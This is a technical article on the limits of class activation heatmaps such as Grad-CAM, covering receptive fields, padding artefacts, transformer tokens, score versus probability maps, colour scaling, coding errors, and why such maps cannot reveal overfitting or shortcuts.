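Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the pixels with the most influence on a cell are concentrated near the centre of its receptive field. If every pixel in the field mattered equally, a ResNet map would give almost no information about location. They measure a pixel's influence by the gradient of the cell's value with respect to that pixel, and define the effective receptive field as the region whose pixels have a non-negligible influence.

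Pixels near the centre of a cell's receptive field influence it most because they have more paths to it. For example, if a single row of pixels passes through three layers of filters that each add up three neighbouring values, the receptive field is seven pixels wide, and those pixels reach the output by 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one.

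With more layers, the counts approach a Gaussian, or bell curve. For $n$ layers with stride 1 and equal weights in filters of width $k$, Luo and colleagues derive its standard deviation:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

With 3×3 filters, a 25-layer network has a theoretical receptive field 51 pixels wide, and the spread of influence within it has a standard deviation of about 4 pixels. With 100 layers, the field is 201 pixels wide and the standard deviation is about 8. Making the network four times as deep therefore roughly quadruples the theoretical field but only doubles the spread of influence.

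The derivation covers simplified networks, so measurements on trained ones matter more. Kim and colleagues took the central cell of the last 7×7 grid in several trained ResNets, averaged its channels and computed the gradient of that average with respect to each pixel. They kept the positive gradients, averaged them over a test set of bird photographs and fitted a Gaussian. For ResNet-50, the standard deviation was 65 pixels horizontally and 62 vertically. For ResNet-101, it was about 60 in both directions, although that network's theoretical field is more than twice as wide as ResNet-50's. In theory, the spread should grow with the square root of depth, but in these networks it levelled off.

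These numbers only partly support the overlay. Influence peaks near the cell, but a standard deviation of 63 pixels is about two cell widths. With a Gaussian that wide, only about 4% of the influence comes from the cell's own square, and about 31% from the 3×3 block of squares centred on it.

The average also hides differences between channels and between photographs. A broad hot area in the upper left of a ResNet-50 map is therefore some evidence that the upper left of the picture mattered, but a difference between two adjacent cells is weak evidence of which square the network used.

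The map could show this uncertainty. In *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field*, Kim and colleagues replace interpolation with Gaussian upsampling, which spreads each cell's value over the image in a bell curve whose width matches the measured effective receptive field. For VGG-16, the standard deviations were about 32 and 33 pixels. They combine this with cell-by-cell gradients, using the same formula as HiResCAM before negative values are removed.

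In a test that used each map as a mask on the image, the network's confidence fell by an average of 46.6% with Grad-CAM and 21.9% with the new method. But the new maps are wider, so they leave more of the image visible. When every method kept half of the pixels, the drops were 47.9% and 39.9%, so most of the advantage came from the size of the maps. The remaining difference may come from the upsampling, the gradients or both.

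### Finding the pixels that influence one cell

An average field doesn't show what a particular cell depends on in a particular photograph. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) investigated this with a technique they adapted from adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to alter a network's output.

The method picks one cell in the last feature maps and searches for a change to the image that brings all of that cell's channels to zero. At each step, it computes how every pixel affects the total size of the cell's values and adjusts the pixels to reduce that total, each by at most one brightness level out of 255. After 500 steps, it takes the absolute difference between the original and altered images, converts it to greyscale, blurs it slightly and rescales it. Bright areas in the result show where the search changed the image most.

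In Zhang and Günther's ResNet-101 example, a photograph of a bear, some cells led to changes in a small part of the animal, such as the head or an ear. Others led to changes across the body and background, far outside the squares that an overlay would assign to them.

They repeated the exercise on a face in profile with three face-recognition networks. In the shallowest (labelled IResNet34 in the figure but IResNet18 in the description of the experiments), each cell depended mostly on a fixed area near its position. In IResNet50 and IResNet101, cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face. A heatmap from one of the deeper networks might therefore colour the forehead or the hair because of information from the eyes and nose.

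Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarging a CAM in the usual way is unreliable for deep networks. Their pictures refute the assumption that only the pixels under a cell affect it, but the receptive-field formula had already ruled that out. The pictures are weaker evidence of how far off a typical map is, because the paper doesn't measure what share of the changes fell outside each cell's square. Each picture also has its own brightness scale, so a wide, faint influence can look the same as a wide, strong one.

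Finding pixels that can bring a cell to zero also doesn't necessarily explain why the cell was active. Adding a distracting texture to the background might bring it to zero even if the background had contributed nothing before. Covering the same areas with neutral content would help to show whether they had contributed.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that coarse maps are still useful for large regions. Zhang and Günther removed the pixels that each method ranked highest and scored how far the classifier's performance fell, with higher scores for faster falls. With 10% of the pixels removed, a FAME map of the class score got 0.43 and Grad-CAM got 0.27. At 30% the scores were 1.15 and 1.04, and at 50% Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, at 2.26 to 2.17. These results are consistent with Grad-CAM finding roughly the right part of the picture but ranking individual pixels poorly.

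### Borders and blind spots

A 3×3 filter centred on the edge of a grid has no values to read on one side. Most networks solve this with zero padding, a border of zeros around the grid. Suppose every cell has the value 1 and the filter adds up the nine values it covers. The total is 9 in the interior, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner, so a uniform input produces an output with lower values around the border. On a 7×7 grid, this affects 24 of the 49 cells, and the filters in each later layer carry the effect further inwards.

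In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) traced a detection failure to this effect. A traffic-light detector gave a small light a high score in one frame of a driving sequence, then missed it in the next, after the scene had shifted slightly. The detector's feature maps contained horizontal and vertical lines that matched nothing in the street. Near the top of the image, these lines raised the score for "background" and lowered the score for "traffic light". A clearly visible light in that band scored only 7%, and the detector found it again when the whole scene was moved up or down.

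Replacing the zeros with mirrored values from the edge of the grid largely removed the lines. After retraining, the detector's average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, rose from 49.6% to 57%. A detection counted as correct only if it overlapped the true box by at least half.

Image classifiers are less affected, partly because their subjects tend to be away from the edge. But the usual input size of 224×224 pixels causes a lopsided version of the problem, because when a ResNet shrinks the image, its filters use the zero padding at the top and left but never reach the padding at the bottom and right. Alsallakh and colleagues found that this makes some of the learned filters asymmetric. An input of 225×225 pixels avoids the problem, and retraining ResNet-50 at that size raised its accuracy from 75.7% to 76.0%.

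Alsallakh and colleagues examined feature maps and detection scores, not CAMs, but a CAM is a weighted sum of feature maps and so can inherit their lines. Channels with positive weights turn a bright frame into a warm edge, and a reader might suspect that the model relies on a label printed in the margin. The map can be accurate about the border cells, since they do contribute to the score, but it is a mistake to attribute their values to something in the picture. Conversely, a cold band across an object may correctly show that the model responds poorly to objects in that position.

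Averaging the maps of many images is an easy way to look for such patterns, because the varying content averages out and a fixed pattern remains. But the average also keeps whatever the images have in common. In the traffic-light data, one filter's average was high in the top half of the scene and another's was high over the road, which reflects the usual layout of streets.

A blank image removes that ambiguity, because any structure in its feature maps must come from the network. Alsallakh and colleagues used an input of zeros, which matches the padding, so the first layer's output was flat and the frame appeared from the second layer on. To repeat this test, the values need to be zero after preprocessing, because many programs subtract an average colour from each image, which makes black pixels nonzero. The values should also be compared before rescaling, since stretching the colour scale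 can make a faint pattern on a blank image look strong. Shifting a real photograph by some pixels is a further check, because a hot spot caused by an object should move with the object, while one caused by padding should stay near the same edge.

Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by building AnchorNet, a small classifier without padding. Each cell in its final 17×17 grid depends only on one known patch of 95×95 pixels. They used its CAM to choose patches and passed these to a ResNet-50. Given a single patch chosen this way, the ResNet-50 classified 71.6% of images correctly, compared with 58.5% for a random patch, so the map did find informative areas. The patches still overlap heavily, because neighbouring ones are only eight pixels apart. The map also explains only AnchorNet, so it doesn't help diagnose an existing network with padding.

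### Objects smaller than a cell

A 7×7 grid cannot show where something lies within a 32-pixel square. If a lesion and a printed marker both fall within the same cell, they share one number, and no choice of channel weights can separate them. The interpolated peak sits at the centre of the square, up to 16 pixels from the object horizontally and vertically. Each cell covers more of the original image if a program shrinks it before classification. For an X-ray reduced from 2,240 pixels across to 224, each cell covers a square 320 pixels across in the original.

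Taking the map from an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but the guarantees that hold for the last layer no longer apply. Enlarging the input also adds cells, but it changes what the network receives. *FeatUp* (2024) recovers detail from the last layer. It shifts, crops, zooms and flips the image slightly and runs the network on each version. A small object near the boundary between two cells will fall into one cell in some versions and into its neighbour in others, and these differences help locate it. The method then fits a detailed feature map that reproduces each coarse map when it is transformed in the same way and shrunk to the same size.

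*FeatUp* compares CAMs from several such methods, again by the average drop in confidence, where lower is better. The unenlarged map scored 10.7, bilinear interpolation 10.2, a fast version of FeatUp 9.8, and a slower version, fitted separately to each image, 8.8. Using a larger image made the score worse, at 13.7. The best result is a modest improvement, but it is an average over ordinary images, so it doesn't show how well the method separates two objects within one cell.

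The fast version of *FeatUp* also uses the original photograph to align the features with the edges of objects. Its maps look much sharper as a result, but some of that sharpness comes from the photograph rather than the network. A crisp outline around a tumour, for example, would be partly a copy of the tumour's edge in the scan. Adding cells to the grid also doesn't narrow each cell's receptive field. *FeatUp* notes that removing the final strides from a convolutional network gives a finer grid but blurry features, because each cell still gathers information from a wide area.

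### Vision transformers

A vision transformer that cuts a 224×224 image into patches of 16×16 pixels has 196 patch tokens, which software can arrange in a 14×14 grid and enlarge like any other map. The recursion for receptive fields doesn't apply, because each token can contain information from every patch after a single attention layer. Counting paths also gives no reason to expect influence to peak near a token's own patch. Each layer normally adds its result to the token's existing content, which helps preserve local information, but training determines how much of it survives.

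A CAM can show each token's exact contribution to the score and still highlight the wrong part of the image. Suppose an image has two patches, an object whose token has the value 8 and a background whose token has the value 0. An attention layer sets the background token to 75% of the object's value, which is 6, and sets the object token to the background's value, 0. If the final layer adds the two tokens, the score is 6, and a CAM assigns all of it to the background, even though replacing the object with more background would reduce the score to zero.

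Real transformers do something similar. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that a small share of the patch tokens in several large trained models had far larger norms, or overall magnitudes, than the rest. These tokens tended to lie on uniform background patches. Simple classifiers could recover less about a patch's position and pixels from them than from ordinary tokens, but more about the class of the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the models reuse uninformative patches to store information about the entire picture. When they trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch, the unusually large norms disappeared from the patch tokens.

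"Vision Transformers Need Registers" studied features and attention maps, but its findings imply that bright isolated squares in an empty sky on a CAM-style map could reflect where a transformer stores information about the main subject. The squares could also reflect a real dependence on the sky, so a reader should cover the sky and run the model again before suspecting a shortcut. Adding registers removes one known source of such squares, but attention still mixes information between the remaining tokens.

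The choice of layer also causes problems. Wall and colleagues' nearly blank maps came from the final layer, where the patch tokens no longer affect the score. Using the input of the last attention layer instead restores the gradients, because the extra token that feeds the classifier still takes information from the patches there. But those patch tokens have already passed through all the earlier attention layers, so a map with strong colours at that depth can still highlight the wrong place. Models that average their patch tokens before classification avoid the blank maps. If a single linear layer follows the averaging, as in the two-patch example, the CAM adds up to the score apart from any bias.

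## How the chosen score and the colour scale change the picture

A network answers with the class that has the highest score, so a map of the "cat" score alone may not explain why it answered "cat" rather than "dog", even if the map's cells add up exactly to that score. The person drawing the map also chooses which class to show, how to treat negative values and how to turn numbers into colours. Any of these choices can move or create a hot spot without any change to the model.

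### A hot spot with no effect on the answer

A hypothetical network produces a two-cell map for each of two classes, and each class score is the mean of that class's map. The map for "cat" is (4, 0) and the map for "dog" is (1, 0). If the right-hand cell then responds to a feature that cats and dogs share, such as fur, its value rises by 6 in both maps.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Map for "cat" | (4, 0) | (4, 6) |
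| Map for "dog" | (1, 0) | (1, 6) |
| Scores for "cat" and "dog" | 2 and 0.5 | 5 and 3.5 |
| Difference between the scores | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| "Cat" map minus "dog" map | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |

The peak of the cat map moves from the left cell to the right cell. The new map is accurate, because the right cell contributes 3 of the 5 points for "cat". But it also contributes 3 points to "dog", so it does not affect the choice between them.

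The probability stays the same because softmax responds only to differences between scores. Adding the same amount $t$ to every score multiplies every exponential by $e^t$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{S_c+t}}{\sum_k e^{S_k+t}} = \frac{e^t\, e^{S_c}}{e^t \sum_k e^{S_k}} = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that $t$ can depend on the image, as long as it is the same for every class. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities but very different score maps.

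*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a change to a trained VGG19 that leaves its probabilities the same. The change adds ten times the sum of the activations in the top-left cell of the final pooling layer to every class score. Grad-CAM maps of the scores then highlight the top-left corner, whether the class is "soccer ball" or "maze", but maps of the probabilities do not change.

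Lerma and Lucas altered the network on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show how large this effect is in ordinary networks. Many training recipes shrink all the weights slightly at every step, which gradually removes anything that the final linear layer adds equally to every class. Evidence shared by only a few similar classes tends to remain, because it helps separate them from all the others. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows an example with a blue grosbeak, whose blue body resembles that of another bird, the grandala. The maps for the two species were nearly identical, although the birds differ in their wings.

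### Maps of the difference between classes

A contrastive map explains why a network scored one class above another. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM to answer "Why P, rather than Q?" instead of "Why P?" The simplest contrastive map is one class's map minus the other's. In the two-cell example, this gives (3, 0) with or without the fur.

Finer-CAM applies an existing CAM method to the score for the target class minus $\gamma$ times the score for a similar class. Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6 and average over the three most similar classes. Shared evidence cancels completely only when $\gamma$ is 1. In the example with fur, setting $\gamma$ to 0.6 gives cell values of (3.4, 2.4), so the peak returns to the left cell but some of the fur remains visible.

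A contrastive map also depends on the class chosen for comparison. For a photograph of an Andean siskin, a small yellow bird, Finer-CAM highlighted the wing, the head or the back, depending on which of three similar species it used for comparison. The map is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the comparison class.

To test Finer-CAM, Zhang and colleagues masked the top 5% of pixels and measured how much further the target's probability fell than that of the most similar class. On a set of 525 bird species, the difference was 0.174 for Grad-CAM and 0.192 for Finer-CAM. Comparing the target only with the second-ranked class raised Finer-CAM's result to 0.198, but comparing it only with the fourth-ranked class gave 0.174, the same as Grad-CAM. The gain is modest, and the measure favours methods that compare the target with similar classes, as Finer-CAM does.

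Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, examined how often maps for different classes coincide. For images that a network had classified correctly, they compared the hottest 5% of pixels in the maps for its top two classes. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet-201 but failed on ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt.

Their own method, CASE, passed on all four networks. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target and averages their gradients. It then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as this average, and weights the activations by what remains.

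But this test measures how different two maps are, and random maps would pass it easily. Conversely, the maps (4, 6) and (1, 6) peak in the same cell even though each is accurate for its own score. Williamson and colleagues therefore also removed the hottest 5% of pixels and measured the drop in confidence. CASE did not differ significantly from Grad-CAM on any of the four networks (on ResNet-50, the drops were 0.141 and 0.136). On VGG-19, LayerCAM and Score-CAM caused significantly larger drops than CASE. So CASE makes the maps more distinct, but there is no sign that it finds regions that matter more to the predicted class's probability.

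*CAPE* (Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues, 2024) changes the classifier. In an ordinary network, softmax comes after the average over cells, so the final probability is not a sum of probabilities from each cell. CAPE applies softmax inside each cell to get class probabilities for that cell. A second softmax sets each cell's weight according to its average value over all classes. The weighted probabilities add up to the new classifier's prediction, so every cell has a share in percentage points. In one photograph of a German shepherd, the largest share was 2.9 points out of a total of 32.9%.

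The original classifier had given the same photograph 73.9%. Chowdhury and colleagues train the new output layer to imitate the old one, but the two still disagree on some images. Fitting CAPE to a trained ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 74.4%.

CAPE made the maps for the top two classes much more distinct. Chowdhury and colleagues compared the regions above 20% of each map's maximum and found an average overlap of 84.4% for the original CAM and 11.0% for CAPE.

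The two-cell example shows why CAPE cannot explain the original network. Without retraining, CAPE's formula gives "cat" a probability of 0.92 without the fur and 0.51 with it, because the fur shifts nearly all the weight to a cell that doesn't help distinguish the two animals. The original network's probability is 0.82 in both cases. Chowdhury and colleagues themselves warn against using CAPE to explain the classifier it imitates.

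### Raw score or probability

Grad-CAM can also start from the softmax probability instead of the raw score. Cai shows how the resulting maps are related. Write $M_c$ for the score map of class $c$ before the removal of negative values, and $p_c$ for the probability of that class. Then

$$M^{\text{prob}}_c = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \,(M_c - M_k)$$

The probability map is a weighted sum of difference maps, with larger weights for more probable rival classes. The formula holds for both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. In the two-cell example, it gives 0.82 × 0.18 × (3, 0), or about (0.45, 0), with or without the fur.

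In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) tested whether this matters in practice by repeating experiments from Wang and Wang (2022). They used a VGG-16 trained on 200 bird species and chose photographs whose second-ranked class had a probability above 10%. They then kept the areas that a Grad-CAM map marked as positive for a class and blurred the rest, blurring the same number of pixels for both kinds of map.

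The second-ranked class began with an average of 28.8% of the probability shared between the top two classes. Keeping only the areas its map marked as positive raised this to 46.1% with the score map and 75.9% with the probability map. The probability map was therefore much better at finding what favoured one bird over the other. In a separate test on nine networks, small pixel changes guided by the score's gradient mainly raised the score, while those guided by the contrast between classes raised the probability and the accuracy.

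The probability map fades when the network is nearly certain. If both maps in the example were ten times larger, the difference map would be (30, 0), but the probability of "dog" would be about 3 in 10 million and the probability map would shrink to about (0.000009, 0). Rescaling can restore the brightness only while the numbers are large enough for the computer to handle accurately. In Cai's example of an axolotl that ResNet-18 recognised with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, the score map highlighted the animal but the probability map did not.

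Cai's remedy maps the sum of the raw score and the logarithm of the probability. This keeps the map bright but brings back the shared evidence. With the fur, the map for "cat" becomes about (4.5, 6), and its peak is again in the wrong place to explain why the network preferred "cat".

The contrast that Wang and Wang proposed avoids both problems. It subtracts a weighted average of the other classes' maps from the target's map, weighting each class by its share of the probability not assigned to the target. This equals the probability map divided by $p_c(1-p_c)$, the factor that makes that map fade. In the example, the result is (3, 0), or (30, 0) for the larger maps.

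Selvaraju and colleagues defined Grad-CAM with raw scores, but Lerma and Lucas found a published implementation that uses probabilities instead. Two people who report "Grad-CAM" may therefore be showing different quantities.

### Predicted class or true class

Many studies draw the map for the correct label, or use only images that the network classified correctly. Cai argues for drawing the map for the predicted class, because an explanation should also cover the network's mistakes and because the correct label is often unknown in practice.

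The choice of score matters most when the network is wrong. Suppose it calls a tiger shark a hammerhead. A map for "tiger shark" shows the evidence for an answer the network didn't give, and it may cover the whole shark and look sensible. In Cai's example of this mistake, the map for "hammerhead" highlighted the tail. Cai suggests that a user might blame the error on a resemblance between the two species' tails. That is possible, but the tail may have raised the score for "tiger shark" just as much. A diagnosis of the error should use both maps and the difference between them.

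### From numbers to colours

Software typically sets negative values in the small grid of numbers to zero, then enlarges, rescales and colours the grid. The table shows how setting negative values to zero and rescaling change the grids for four images. Rescaling here means dividing each image's values by their own maximum.

| Image | Map | After the cut | After rescaling | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
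| A | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| B | (4, −3) | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| C | (20, 10) | (20, 10) | (1, 0.5) | 15 |
| D | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) | (1, 0.5) | 0.15 |

Grad-CAM sets negative values in its map to zero, so the maps for two images can look the same even when one image contains strong evidence against the class. This step can remove a large part of a map. When Eriksson and colleagues kept the negative values in their Grad-CAM maps of raw scores, the negative areas were much larger than the positive ones in every example they displayed.

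Cutting negative values to zero also distorts later comparisons between maps. If the map for "cat" is (4, −2) and the map for "dog" is (1, −5), the difference is (3, 3), because the right cell counts against "dog" more than against "cat". Subtracting the maps after the cut gives (3, 0), which loses the difference in the right cell. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps gave noisier pictures than mapping the difference in scores.

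The order in which the software interpolates and sets negative values to zero also affects the picture. Halfway between neighbouring cells with values of 4 and −4, interpolating first gives 0. If the software sets negative values to zero first, it interpolates between 4 and 0 and gets 2, so the coloured area grows.

Images C and D also end up identical after rescaling, although the evidence in C is a hundred times stronger. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* explains that researchers rescale each image because the maximum and minimum values vary so much between images that a single threshold would not work for all of them. Rescaling makes sense for drawing boxes around objects, but in diagnosis it puts a bright red spot on every map with any positive value, even if the network found almost nothing.

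Some programs use min-max scaling, which also moves the lowest value to 0. Without the cut at zero, this turns (10, 0, −10) into (1, 0.5, 0), so a cell that contributed nothing gets a colour from the middle of the scale. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) reports that very low values distorted many maps in this way and that dividing by the maximum worked better. Min-max scaling also exaggerates tiny differences, turning an almost uniform map of (5.00, 5.01) into (0, 1).

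Maps used to compare images, classes or models should all share one fixed scale, with its range printed. A fixed scale keeps C and D distinguishable, although a raw score of 15 can still mean different things in different networks.

Many maps use a rainbow scale that runs from blue through green and yellow to red. Some neighbouring colours on this scale look much more different than others, so a gradual change in score can appear to have edges. Blue also looks like a measurement, although it often means zero. For maps that keep their negative values, a scale with white at zero is clearer. Eriksson and colleagues used blue for negative values and red for positive ones.

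A semi-transparent overlay mixes the map's colours with the image underneath. At 50% opacity, pure red becomes pink over white bone on an X-ray and dark red over the black background, although the map has the same value in both places. Showing the map next to the image, with a colour bar, removes this ambiguity.

Some figures show only the area above a threshold, set as a fraction of the map's maximum. Interpolation turns a single hot cell in a 7×7 grid into a spot 64 pixels wide. The spot shrinks to about 51 pixels at a threshold of 20% and to 32 pixels at 50%, so the size of the outline depends on the chosen threshold.

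### Code errors that look like model faults

A programming mistake can produce a map that looks like evidence of a badly trained model. The following errors are easy to make and quick to check.

| Error | What it can look like | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer | The model relies on the background or ignores the image | Print the layer's name and the shape of its output |
| Wrong class index | The model ignores the object | Print the name and score of the mapped class next to the top prediction |
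| Training mode left on | The model relies on random details | Run the image twice, then in a batch with other images; its scores should not change |
| Overlay misaligned | The model looks beside the object | Draw the map over the exact image that entered the network |
| Red and blue swapped | The model relies on everything except the object | Colour a test grid that has a single high value |

Before negative values are set to zero, the cells of a Grad-CAM map from the last feature maps should add up to the class score minus the bias if the network has global average pooling followed by one linear layer. If they don't, the code may be using the wrong layer, the wrong class, or the probability instead of the score.

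The DenseNet-201 results in *CASE* depend heavily on the layer used. All six methods passed the overlap test when the maps came from the network's last convolution. Grad-CAM and three others failed when the maps came from the normalization layer just before pooling. Williamson and colleagues conclude that the convolution has more selective features and that layers closer to the output are not always better. But a DenseNet joins the outputs of many layers before it classifies, and the last convolution supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels. A map of those 32 channels leaves out most of what enters the score, even if it looks distinct.

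One of the results reported for CAPE may come from a wrong class index. On a standard ResNet-50, Grad-CAM from the last layer should match the original CAM. Yet on blood-cell images with two classes, Chowdhury and colleagues report that the maps for the two classes overlapped by 0.1% with CAM and by 100.0% with Grad-CAM. Drawing both Grad-CAM maps for the same class would produce that result, though there may be another cause.

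In training mode, dropout layers switch off values at random, and batch normalization layers rescale features using the other images in the batch instead of stored averages. Running a network in this mode can also overwrite the stored averages, so reloading the model is safest if it was left in training mode by mistake.

Misalignment between the map and the photograph often comes from cropping. Suppose a program shrinks a 1,500×1,000-pixel photograph to 384×256 and passes the central 224×224 pixels to the network. If the program then stretches the map over the whole photograph, evidence from an object 400 pixels from the left edge appears 150 pixels from that edge. A reader could easily conclude that the model relies on the background.

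### What a published heatmap should state

Eriksson and colleagues could reproduce the main measurements of Wang and Wang but not the look of their heatmaps. They suspected a different method of display, which they couldn't confirm because the original paper had not described its procedure. To let others judge or repeat a heatmap, its caption or methods section should give:

- the network, the layer and the CAM method, with a link to the code;
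- the quantity mapped, whether raw score, probability or difference, and the rival class if there is one;
- the mapped class, the predicted class, the true class if known, and the probability of each;
- any resizing or cropping before the image entered the network, and the method used to enlarge the map;
- the treatment of negative values, and whether it came before or after enlargement;
- the map's minimum and maximum before rescaling, and whether other images share the same scale;
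- the colour scale, opacity and threshold;
- the way the authors chose the images.

A map with no technical flaws can still mislead if researchers picked it from hundreds because it looked convincing. Eriksson and colleagues chose their examples at random from the photographs in which the network gave the second-ranked class a probability above 10%.

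## Why overfitting, shortcuts and artefacts can produce the same heatmap

In the PyTorch forum post *Faster RCNN focuses on wrong areas to make predictions*, a user describes training a Faster R-CNN detector on 400 hip X-rays to find the areas around the hip joints. The user reports very good results on both training and validation images, including good overlap between predicted and correct boxes. But Grad-CAM marked background areas, such as the black region beside the hip, and the user asks why.

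A reply points out that a model will use any information that lowers its training loss, and suggests checking whether the background differs between classes. If it does, the model may have learned a shortcut. This is a reasonable first guess, but the background can't reveal a class if the detector has only one kind of object to find. At least four other causes could produce the same heatmap.

### Five ways to get a hot background

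The network may have overfitted by memorising some of its training images. Suppose one X-ray has a scratch in its black margin. A filter that responds to the scratch produces a high value in the cell over it, and training can lower the loss on that image by giving that filter's channel a large weight. The map multiplies the value by the weight, so the margin turns red. The user's good validation results are evidence against this explanation, unless X-rays of the same patients ended up in both the training and validation sets.

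With a shortcut, the margin turns red through the same multiplication, but the cue appears in many images. If one hospital always positions its patients the same way, the joint lies at a nearly constant distance from the edge of the image. The detector could then locate the joint by measuring from the edge, which would work on every new X-ray from that hospital but fail on X-rays framed differently.

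The background may also be legitimately informative. The black area ends at the body's outline, and a hip joint lies at a fairly regular distance from that outline. A cell on the boundary could therefore help to place the box in images from any hospital.

Whether such context is legitimate depends on what the model is for. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, discuss how a model for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) might learn to detect the chest tube used to treat it. Chest tubes accompany pneumothorax in many hospitals, so such a model could pass a test on X-rays from other hospitals. But in an emergency department, it could miss patients who don't have a tube yet.

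The fourth explanation is that the heat is an artefact. The detector has more layers after its feature maps, so Grad-CAM's averaging can colour cells that don't affect the output. A background cell may also be active because its receptive field includes the joint, or because of padding at the border. Rescaling can then show a weak value as bright red.

Finally, the code may draw a good map in the wrong place. Image arrays give the row first and the column second, but many functions in OpenCV, a common image library, expect the opposite order. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook largely written by an AI model according to its preface, calls this mismatch a common source of bugs. If a program swaps the two, a hot spot over a joint at row 180 and column 60 appears at row 60 and column 180. A square map keeps its shape after the swap, so the program reports no error.

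The background can look equally red in all five cases, but the explanations predict different results on new images.

| Explanation | Training images | New images, same source | Images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised images | Good | Worse | Worse |
| Shortcut | Good | Good | Usually worse |
| Informative context | Good | Good | Good, if the context is the same there |
| Artefact or coding error in the map | No effect | No effect | No effect |

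### Why a heatmap cannot measure overfitting

One can measure overfitting without a heatmap by comparing a network's accuracy on its training images with its accuracy on new images from the same source. In an example from Birchfield's textbook, a small network learned to tell plus signs from circles using only 12 noisy images. It classified all 12 correctly but only 72.7% of 150 new ones. Its loss on the new images was lowest after 277 of 400 training rounds and then rose. Training on 240 flipped and rotated copies of the 12 images raised the accuracy on new images to 95.3%.

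A heatmap describes how one network scored one image, so two networks can produce the same map and still perform very differently on new images. Suppose one network recognises a worn hip by the narrowed space between the bones, while another has memorised the fine pattern of bone in each of its 400 training images. On those images, both maps are red over the joint, where a doctor would want them to be, but only the first network also works on new patients.

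Heat on the background is also ambiguous. It can appear because a network uses the body's outline, in which case accuracy may be just as high on test images as on training images, or because the network has memorised scratches in the training images, in which case test accuracy may be much lower.

Researchers still use maps to check for overfitting. *Fourier Transform of Percoll Gradients Boosts CNN Classification of Hereditary Hemolytic Anemias* (2021) describes networks that diagnose inherited anaemias from pictures of blood cells separated into bands by density. The researchers applied Grad-CAM to test images to make sure the networks were "not overfitting on irrelevant features". It is useful to know whether the bands contributed to the answer when the dataset is small, but a network can memorise the bands too. The displayed maps also come from correctly classified images, where overfitting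 did not cause an error.

*Interpreting CNN Predictions using Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) compares Grad-CAM with a second explanation method on an Inception V3 network already known to overfit. The network had learned to recognise 12 musical instruments from photographs of people playing them. Both methods highlighted clothes and background, which the paper attributes to memorisation. That may be right, but the experiment used only the overfitted network, so it doesn't show how a well-fitted network's maps would differ. Clothes and concert halls may also help to identify the instrument in new photographs, in which case the network would have learned a shortcut.

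### Maps of networks that have memorised their data

Researchers can force a network to memorise by shuffling the labels of its training images, so that the labels have no connection with the pictures and the network has to learn them image by image. In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) trained VGG11 networks on small photographs from ten classes, using either true or random labels. Training accuracy reached 100% in both cases. Accuracy on test images was 83.73% with true labels but only about 10% with random labels, which is what guessing would give.

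*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps from networks trained on true labels and networks trained on shuffled labels, using the same test images. The shuffled-label networks were trained until they got more than 95% of the training images right, but they did no better than chance on test images. Their Grad-CAM maps differed from those of the networks trained on true labels and were "more disconnected".

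Some other methods still produced plausible maps for the memorising network. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network, marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence. Another method multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. If black pixels have the value zero, this leaves the background blank and the digit visible, whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for one from a properly trained network.

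The change in Grad-CAM is encouraging because it shows that the method responds to what the network learned. But this change would be hard to use for diagnosis, because someone with a single network has no well-trained version to compare it with, and shuffling all the labels is much more extreme than ordinary overfitting.

*Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* (2019) covers a milder case, in which only some of the training labels are wrong. It shows class activation maps for five images whose wrong labels had gone undetected. In a picture of candles labelled "lobster", the map for the wrong label spread from the candles to the whole lamp. In a picture of a bridge labelled "dock", the wrong label's map left out the right-hand part of the bridge. The examples are few and selected, but in these two the heat covered part of an object, so a reader who expected memorisation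 to show up as heat on an empty background would have missed it.

Memorising networks also differ from one another. Gu and Tresp generated images that produced a high score for each class in one network, showed them to other networks and compared the outputs. Networks trained on true labels responded very similarly, even when they had different designs, but networks trained on the same random labels responded differently even when only their random starting weights differed. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks which perfectly memorise the same random labels still differ substantially on unseen images. The heatmaps of memorising networks may therefore vary between training runs, though neither experiment measured heatmaps.

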